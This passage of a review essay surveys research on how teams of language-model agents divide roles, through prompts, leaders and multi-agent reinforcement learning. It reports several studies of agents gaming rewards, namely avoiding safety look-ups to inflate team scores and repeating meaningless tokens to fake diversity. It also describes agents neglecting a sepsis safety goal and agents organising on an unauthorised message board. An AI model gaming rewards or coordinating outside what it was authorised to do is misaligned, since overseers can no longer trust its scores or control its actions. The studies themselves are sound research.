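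These roles count as assigned under the practical check used earlier once the strategies are fixed, because anyone who reads the strategies can predict who will do what. Unusually, an agent wrote the strategies, and it is unclear whether it wrote them better than a person would have. Two standard hand-designed methods, debate and a layered system called Mixture of Agents, scored 52.7% and 57.3% in mathematics and physics, but the comparisons matched for computing do not include them.

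### When a team can recognise a correct answer

The size of the gain varied between tests. The researchers explain this with demonstrability, a term from organisational psychology for how easily people can tell correct reasoning from incorrect. A correct proof that 17 is prime can convince someone who thought otherwise, but a correct answer to an obscure chemistry question may look no more convincing than a wrong one, so the agent that knows it can easily lose the argument.

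To measure demonstrability, *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* paired a correct solution with an incorrect one from the same team and asked ten outside models which was correct. Ranking the eight tests by demonstrability gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how much the team improved on its strongest member (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The team's own results also support this. On the knowledge and logic tests, at least one of the ten strategies produced a correct answer 87.9% of the time, but the team chose a correct answer only 72.8% of the time.

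Part of the correlation is built in, because the team's final answer depends on a model that does almost the same job as the outside judges. The correlation also rests on only eight tests, and no one has yet tested whether making solutions easier to recognise improves the team's performance. Still, it fits with the results for the team without roles, which depended on an evaluator to detect its wrong answers.

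### Work that falls between the roles

Dividing a task into parts can leave some of the work unassigned. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* by having agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager agent divided it into eight modules for eight other agents to write. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

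The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget for the 100 test patients covered treatment for only 14, while 28 had sepsis. The agents had to decide which goal to give up.

Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points for the two weaker models.

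Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents who would act if alone fail to act in a group because the problem seems to be someone else's. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these three things less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than teams, but only 3.9 points more after adjusting for these behaviours. The researchers did not randomise the behaviours, so this evidence is strong but circumstantial.

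They also tried several remedies:

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5, not statistically significant |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Both specification and safety lead | 31.8 |

The safety lead could change any agent's code and had to make sure that the whole program met the safety goal. Asking agents to review one another's work did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. A duty shared by all eight agents doesn't establish who should act first. This is a form of the symmetry problem from the two-action game.

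In a second task, teams built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Combining the specification with a safety lead was again the most reliable remedy, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6. The link with diffusion of responsibility was weaker in this task than in the first. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

The baseline teams in these experiments already had assigned tasks, so the results do not compare assigned roles with roles that agents choose. They show that agents with narrow assignments often do not take on a missing job on their own, and that a designer can fix this by assigning that one job. The manager still chose which agent would do it.

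### Leaders, appointed and otherwise

This problem is harder when agents serve different people, because no agent represents the group. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), 4 to 16 agents shared a computing budget too small for all their users' jobs. The agents could message one another, but none had the task of deciding which jobs mattered most.

Teams of Claude Opus 5 completed jobs worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for a single agent that served every user. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

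Adding a team lead, an agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own, raised the result at every group size by 13 to 57 percentage points, measured as a share of the best possible total. It helped even when the lead could only give advice. But every lead was told to spend the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, and the single agent was not given this instruction. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of having a leader from the effect of the instruction.

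Another experiment by Paliskara and colleagues helps with that question. Four agents each had to get a software fix into a release before a deadline, and there was not enough testing capacity for all four. These are the results in the hardest version, as a share of the best possible value:

| Team | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No leader | 65% | 55% |
| Leader without guidance | 38% | 44% |
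| Leader, with everyone told the order of priority and the last fix dropped | 95% | 96% |
| One agent serving all four users | 79% | 79% |

A leader helped only by supplying the agreed order of priority that the team lacked. A leader without guidance made results worse. With no leader, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority reached 97%, and Sonnet 5 agents reached 95% if they also knew to drop the last fix. Several of these figures come from only five runs, but the differences are large.

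In a third setting, agents placed a group order for food or accommodation. Letting only a leader complete the order made almost no difference. The orders went wrong because agents often completed them before reading their messages. When the researchers blocked the purchase until agents had read their messages, 73.1% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% when the runs were repeated without the block.

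Teams seldom produce a lasting leader on their own. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) examined 707 runs in which agents using Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B shared a forum and had no assigned roles. Agents gave at least eight instructions to named teammates in 149 of these runs, but a single agent gave most of the instructions throughout the run in only five of those 149.

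In one of the five, the agents were searching for the source of groundwater contamination and could each submit an answer only once every two minutes. One agent divided the work, settled disputes and organised the submissions for five hours. It wrote 31 of the 56 instructions to named teammates. The team's best score rose from 60.3 to 67.9 while this agent led, and then to 73.05 after it stopped. The team finished fourth of ten teams of the same size, so having a leader gave it no obvious advantage.

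A leader that emerges on its own may also serve the wrong purpose. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* reports that one agent issued hundreds of assignments on the unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents created in July 2026. The agent also appointed recruiters to find agents willing to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

### When to leave the choice to the agents

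Agents that choose their own roles, or have none, can match or beat a team with assigned roles when they can see what the others have finished or get reliable feedback on whether an answer is right. The chain of agents could see finished work, and the mathematics team without roles had reliable feedback. Agents with neither tend to duplicate work or repeat a mistake, as happened in the Shared protocol and in the team that received no feedback.

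The evidence favours assigning jobs that concern the whole task rather than one part of it, such as testing the complete program or ranking everyone's requests. A designer may need to assign only such a job and can let the agents choose the rest. The assigned agent also needs the authority or information to do the job. A job title alone achieves little, which may be why the different forms of organisation in Anthropic's prompts made so little difference to its game-building groups.

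Stronger models may be better at choosing roles, but the only direct evidence is a small gain for Claude and a loss for GLM-5. Using a stronger model also did not protect teams from diffusion of responsibility. The strongest model in the sepsis experiment had the largest gap in that experiment but the smallest in the news experiment, so a developer could not have predicted its gap in one experiment from its gap in the other.

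Strong models may also have less need for a team. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing 260 configurations with the same prompts, tools and computing budget, varying only the model and how agents coordinated. The results for the learned strategies are consistent with this in knowledge and logic, where one model playing every part nearly matched the team. With equal computing, the learned strategies had a clear advantage in mathematics and physics, where the models had different strengths and could check solutions.

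## Roles that appear through training

Training changes an agent's weights, which stay the same when agents learn team strategies as text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt, and training adjusts its weights to make the choices from high-scoring attempts more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train this way at once, so each must adapt to partners that are also changing.

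### One score for the whole team

Suppose seven agents play a game four times and collect 60, 80, 100 and 120 apples in total. A common training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each total with the others:

advantage = (total − average) / standard deviation

The four games average 90 apples, with a standard deviation of 22.4, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then makes every choice made in the 120-apple game more likely, including those of an agent that stood still throughout.

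A team reward does not show whose action earned it, which is called the credit assignment problem. Useless choices should occur about as often in bad games as in good ones, so their effects should roughly cancel over time. But that can take many games, and more agents add more noise.

If each agent were scored only for the apples it ate, an agent that kept the orchard growing would earn nothing. Another approach is to estimate what the team would have scored if one agent had acted differently, and credit that agent with the difference. This is more precise but needs extra games or a reliable way to predict their results.

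### Cleaners and eaters

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) used a single team score to train models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Its main example is Cleanup, in which seven agents share an orchard and a river for 150 steps. Dirt builds up in the river, and apples grow back only while the dirt level is low. Cleaning earns nothing directly, but the apples stop growing if everyone eats and go uncollected if everyone cleans.

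The untrained models could not play when they had to choose individual moves. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B fired its cleaning beam in 95.8% of decisions without ever turning to face the dirt first. Training on individual moves raised the share of decisions spent firing to 98.4%. The team kept scoring zero, so it had no higher-scoring games to learn from.

Mao and Perrault therefore gave the agents a menu of larger actions, such as eating a particular apple, cleaning a particular patch of dirt, or going to the river or the orchard. A planning program turned each choice into moves. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the actions from the game's source code. A fixed algorithm then used records of random play to find conditions in which an action always failed, and hid the action from the menu whenever those conditions held.

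Each agent also had its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a model's fixed original weights. For a block of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an adapter of the size used here has 64,000 trainable weights instead of a million. The team played four games in each round of training. Every agent received the same advantage for a game, but training updated each adapter using only its own agent's choices, so small differences between agents could accumulate.

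The Qwen3-4B teams collected an average of 92.85 apples across five training runs. In the run that Mao and Perrault examined for roles, three agents stayed in the orchard and ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three stayed on the riverbank, cleaned the river and ate none, and one barely moved.

This is a clear division of labour, and chance is unlikely to have left three agents with no apples while three others ate nearly 60 each. But Mao and Perrault checked the roles in only one training run. The numbers are also hard to reconcile with the team's average, because three agents eating at least 57 apples each would have collected at least 171 together. Other models gave less consistent results. Google's gemma-4-E4B averaged 60.25 apples, with a standard deviation of 39.40 between runs.

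The roles pass the practical check for emergence, because someone who had read the prompts, code and reward could guess that some agents would clean and others eat, but not which. The designers did supply the possible jobs, since the menu lists both workplaces. They also removed much of the conflict of interest by rewarding every agent for the team's total, so a cleaner lost nothing when someone else ate the apples. It is unclear whether the seventh agent contributed anything, but a run without it could test this.

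### Two kitchens

A team can also score highly without cooperating. In Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, cook them, put the soup on a plate and deliver it. Mao and Perrault used two kitchens, each divided in half with one cook per side. In the first, Asymmetric Advantages, each half has everything needed to make soup. In the second, Forced Coordination, one side has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window, so the cooks must pass items across a counter.

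They then tested each trained agent without its partner:

| Kitchen | Deliveries by the trained pair | Deliveries by each agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Each cook can work alone | 6.80 | 4 and 2 |
| Cooks must pass items | 7.57 | 0 and 0 |

In the first kitchen, the pair never used the counter to pass anything to each other. One agent chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also did the later steps, while the other waited 72% of the time. Both had learned the whole job, so the team's score was not evidence of cooperation.

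Mao and Perrault describe this pair as one worker and one idler. That may go too far, because the better agent made only four deliveries alone, while the pair made nearly seven. The pair's total is close to the sum of the two solo results, as it would be if two cooks worked side by side without helping each other. The solo test measures what each agent can do alone, but not how much it does when its partner is there.

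In the second kitchen, every delivery required a hand-off, so the trained pair must have cooperated. The untrained pair delivered nothing. Cooks working alone also delivered nothing, but this adds little evidence because no cook, however well trained, could finish a soup alone there. Training produced a working exchange between the two cooks, but the layout had already determined which one would fetch ingredients and which would use the pots.

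### Restraint in Commons Harvest

In the third game, Commons Harvest, doing less can help the team. Seven agents eat apples from six patches for 400 steps. A patch can regrow only if at least one apple remains, so an agent that eats the last one destroys the patch.

Untrained Qwen3-4B agents with the menu used up all six patches by about step 200. After training, an average of about two and a half patches survived to the end, and roughly two agents harvested while the others waited. The team's total rose from 76.73 to 98.29 apples.

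The reward rose 28%, although Mao and Perrault describe it as nearly flat and say it barely reflects the agents' restraint. Training rewarded the team's total, which gave the agents a reason to protect the patches. The apple count does understate the change in one respect, because it doesn't show that the trained team still had patches left to harvest when the game ended.

Waiting is useful in this game but may waste time in the first kitchen, so the number of idle agents is a poor measure of cooperation unless we know what would happen if they acted. It is also unclear whether the same two agents always harvest, as they would if these were lasting roles.

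### Separate and shared weights

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Mao and Perrault trained several versions with Qwen3-4B. The table gives average apples for Cleanup and Commons Harvest, and average deliveries for the kitchen where each cook can work alone:

| Version | Cleanup | Overcooked | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu, no training | 0.00 | 0.20 | 76.63 |
| Menu, one adapter shared by all agents | 0.10 | 2.25 | 90.44 |
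| Separate adapters, commands written freely instead of chosen from a menu | 59.70 | 0.00 | 91.74 |
| Menu and separate adapters | 93.25 | 6.80 | 95.68 |

Sharing an adapter did little harm in Commons Harvest but almost completely prevented success in Cleanup. Mao and Perrault explain that some agents' experience trains the shared weights towards cleaning while other agents' experience trains them towards eating. During training, the team occasionally collected about 55 apples in a round but then lost the ability.

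Agents that share weights could in principle still learn different roles, because each agent's prompt includes its number and position. For example, they could learn that agents 0 to 2 clean and the rest eat. This training did not produce such a rule, at least in the single run that Mao and Perrault tried.

Separate adapters were not enough to create roles either. When agents wrote commands freely, all seven ate apples, and the agent that ate the most changed from episode to episode. In the first kitchen, two separate adapters each learned the whole job. Separate adapters make it easier for agents to specialise, but the task also has to reward specialising, and the available actions have to make different habits easy to learn.

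*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained one agent to search for information and another to write answers, using Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The agents did slightly better early in training when they shared an adapter, perhaps because each benefited from what the other learned. Separate adapters later overtook the shared one, and their lead kept growing. The designers had assigned the two roles, so the experiment tested how well agents learn different jobs, not whether they develop roles on their own.

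*NeuroMAS* (2026) addresses that question more directly. Its agents have no written roles and differ only in their adapters, their place in a communication network and the format of their output. After training a network of five agents, the researchers tested whether each adapter was most active in the position where it had been trained, and they interpret the results as evidence of specialisation. But an adapter can become tuned to the messages that arrive at one position without doing a distinct job. The researchers also chose the network, which determines which agents receive whose work.

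### Roles extracted from past runs

ExRole derives roles from what earlier teams did and assigns them to new teams. Liu and colleagues started with 64 training runs in which three agents searched for answers to questions from MuSiQue, a test whose questions each require several pieces of evidence. They described each turn with 30 numbers, such as how often the agent had searched and how early it had spoken. They trained a small network to predict from these numbers the agent's next action, whether it would find useful evidence later, and the team's final reward. A clustering algorithm then grouped turns with similar predictions and behaviour, and each group became a role.

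The designers had already written four job titles: Researcher, Coordinator, Verifier and Analyst. A fixed scoring rule matched each cluster to a title and turned the match into an instruction. For example, frequent early searches counted toward Researcher, and well-supported late answers counted toward Verifier. The software then gave each agent one role and trained the team further.

The table shows the share of exact answers on three tests, with 200 questions in each:

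| Team | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16.5% | 36.5% | 27.0% |
| Three agents without roles | 20.0% | 38.0% | 33.5% |
| Three agents with hand-written roles | 13.0% | 31.5% | 33.0% |
| ExRole with one shared adapter | 31.5% | 49.0% | 30.0% |

ExRole did much better than the alternatives on the first two tests but worse than the other teams on HotpotQA, where agents had to search all of Wikipedia. Most of the 11.5-point lead over the team without roles in the table seems to come from something other than the roles, probably the way the team was trained. In a separate experiment on MuSiQue, Liu and colleagues trained four versions of the team under matched conditions. The full version got 30.0% right, and removing only the extracted roles gave 26.5%. A version with neither the roles nor credit for individual turns got 29.0%, two questions fewer than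 the full version.

The roles did affect behaviour. When Liu and colleagues swapped the agents' roles and changed the speaking order, differences in how often agents searched followed the role rather than the agent. Researchers searched on 96.6% of their turns, Analysts on 85.8% and Verifiers on 61.3%. A version that emphasised different parts of the adapter for each role scored 30.0% on MuSiQue and 50.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which is not reliably different from the shared adapter's scores. So one set of weights can evidently support several roles if the prompt tells each agent which one it has.

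These roles are already assigned when a new team starts work. Their content comes partly from past behaviour, but people supplied the measurements, job titles, instruction templates and the agents' speaking order. They also wrote a detailed reward that includes a bonus for a well-supported decision by a verifier, so they described one of the jobs in the reward.

### One rule for anonymous agents

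Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Waggle*, took nearly the opposite approach by training a single rule that every agent follows. The agents are given no names, roles or information about the group's size. Each agent sees its own evidence, recent messages from its neighbours and any conclusion it has provisionally committed to. It then chooses an action and a message, and decides whether to change its commitment.

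Zou and colleagues taught the agents this rule without a team reward, by training Qwen3-4B to imitate decisions that GPT-4o made from the same kind of local view. They also trained it to make the same decision when neighbours' labels or order changed, and to predict how its surroundings would change. These two additions had little effect on ordinary task success but helped groups correct themselves. When new evidence contradicted an established conclusion, groups with the full training recovered in 88.5% of cases, compared with 80.0% for groups trained only to imitate.

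The rule worked in fairly large groups. In one test with 64 agents, each agent held a private piece of data and could communicate with only a few neighbours. Waggle solved 58.2% of the tasks. The best alternative, in which all agents shared a different trained model, solved 43.7%, and a hand-written rule solved 15.0%.

Much of the coordination still depended on human-designed software, which checked whether each decision was legal, carried messages between neighbours and deleted them after a limited time. In the spatial tasks, the software also defined when an agent had enough consistent support from its neighbours to commit. Recovery collapsed when the researchers removed either the handling of conflicting evidence or the ability to withdraw a commitment.

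Having all agents follow the same rule also limits what the group can do, since identical agents in a ring cannot choose a single leader without randomness. When Zou and colleagues gave each agent a private random number, the average score for choosing a leader rose from 0.50 to 0.80. The instructions mentioned that smaller numbers could break ties, so the designers supplied part of the solution as well as the randomness.

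Waggle's agents can act differently because they have different evidence and neighbours, but they remain interchangeable. The group organises itself through temporary commitments, which help the agents coordinate but don't give them specialised roles.

### Credit in words

*LangMARL* addresses credit assignment directly, without changing any weights. Each agent has a written policy, a set of instructions it reads before acting. After several attempts at a task, a language model acting as critic reads the complete record and explains how each agent helped or hindered the team. Other model calls turn these comments into suggested changes, combine the suggestions from different attempts and rewrite each agent's policy.

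An example from Overcooked shows why individual comments can help. One cook kept putting out plates while the other waited for an onion. From a team score, both would learn only that the order had failed. The critic identified the first cook's priorities as the cause and told it to pay attention to what its partner needed.

With GPT-4o mini, the method raised the average reward in the Forced Coordination kitchen from 73.3 with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 148.9. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work alone, the reward rose only from 226.7 to 244.4. Scores fell when *LangMARL* replaced the individual comments with a shared global reward. This supports the idea that assigning credit helps, though the comments also contain far more information than a numerical reward.

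The evidence for roles is weaker. Two problem solvers became a builder and a critic over five rounds of learning, but this is one illustrated case rather than a measurement across many runs, and it does not show that the roles caused the improvement in coding scores. The designers supplied the critic that advises the agents, the procedure for rewriting policies and a prompt template that already calls each agent "specialized". In the onion example, no person wrote the critic's advice, but the cook did not have to discover its role through trial and error.

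### Idle agents and shortcuts

Training can also weaken a role that a designer has assigned. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of agents solving mathematics problems. One agent plans and monitors the solution, and the other carries out the reasoning. Both use the same weights, with different prompts, and learn from whether the final answer is right.

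The researchers measured an agent's influence by preventing the model from using one of that agent's messages and recording how much the predicted wording of the next message changed. Before training, both agents had considerable influence. Afterwards, the reasoning agent had much less, and it often left its turn blank or summarised the plan. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, went from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three problems. The clearer finding is that training made one agent nearly redundant without improving the team.

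Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the learning signal by the number of turns. If two otherwise equal conversations reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight, so training favours less discussion. They argue that the same bias applies to wrong answers, but their formula implies the reverse, since it also gives more weight to the penalty for a short wrong conversation. The explanation therefore works best when the pair is already getting many answers right.

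Telling agents not to give trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6%, and the full remedy raised it to 78.4%. The full remedy removes the division, gives more credit to messages that influence later steps, and rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when that helps. Removing the division alone did not fully solve the problem. The remedy is another designed form of credit assignment, and it protects roles that people chose in advance.

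Agents can also raise their team's score by finding a way to avoid cooperating. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave each agent a list of options, one of which was secretly unsafe. Only a partner could look up which one, and a partner that did so lost 0.10 points and the chance to earn its own reward. An automatic method then repeatedly rewrote the agents' prompts to raise their score.

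For Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of look-ups fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option always had the highest visible value, and the new prompt let agents avoid it without asking anyone. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the link between value and safety, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was unsafe. The agents had found a sensible shortcut for this game, but someone who looked only at the score would have concluded that they had learned to help each other.

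Malenfant's remedy compares complete runs with and without a look-up, in pairs of games that look identical but have different unsafe options. An agent can't succeed in both games by guessing from appearances, so a look-up gets credit for the difference it makes. Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.8 then kept looking up and sharing the information under all three arrangements. Smaller models had trouble using what they were told. In both this remedy and Zhang and colleagues', the designer chose in advance which kind of cooperation to reward.

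### Lost variety

Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate while narrowing the range of solutions it tries. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines this in single models trained on problems whose answers a program can check. After training, models are more likely to be right on one attempt but can be less likely to get at least one correct answer in many attempts.

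Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. Training might change these rates to 90% and 0.2%. Its average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 26% to about 45%, but its chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 100 attempts would fall from 87% to 18%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to continued training on problems the model can already solve, which makes it favour its usual solutions even more. When they trained models only on problems the models had not been seen to solve, the models solved more of the difficult problems within 256 attempts than they had before training. The study did not test teams, but copies of a model narrowed in this way would probably have fewer different ideas to share.

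Rewarding variety directly has not solved this. In an experiment in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, reinforcement learning for diversity made separate runs of interacting models differ more from one another, but the models did this by repeating different meaningless tokens in each run.
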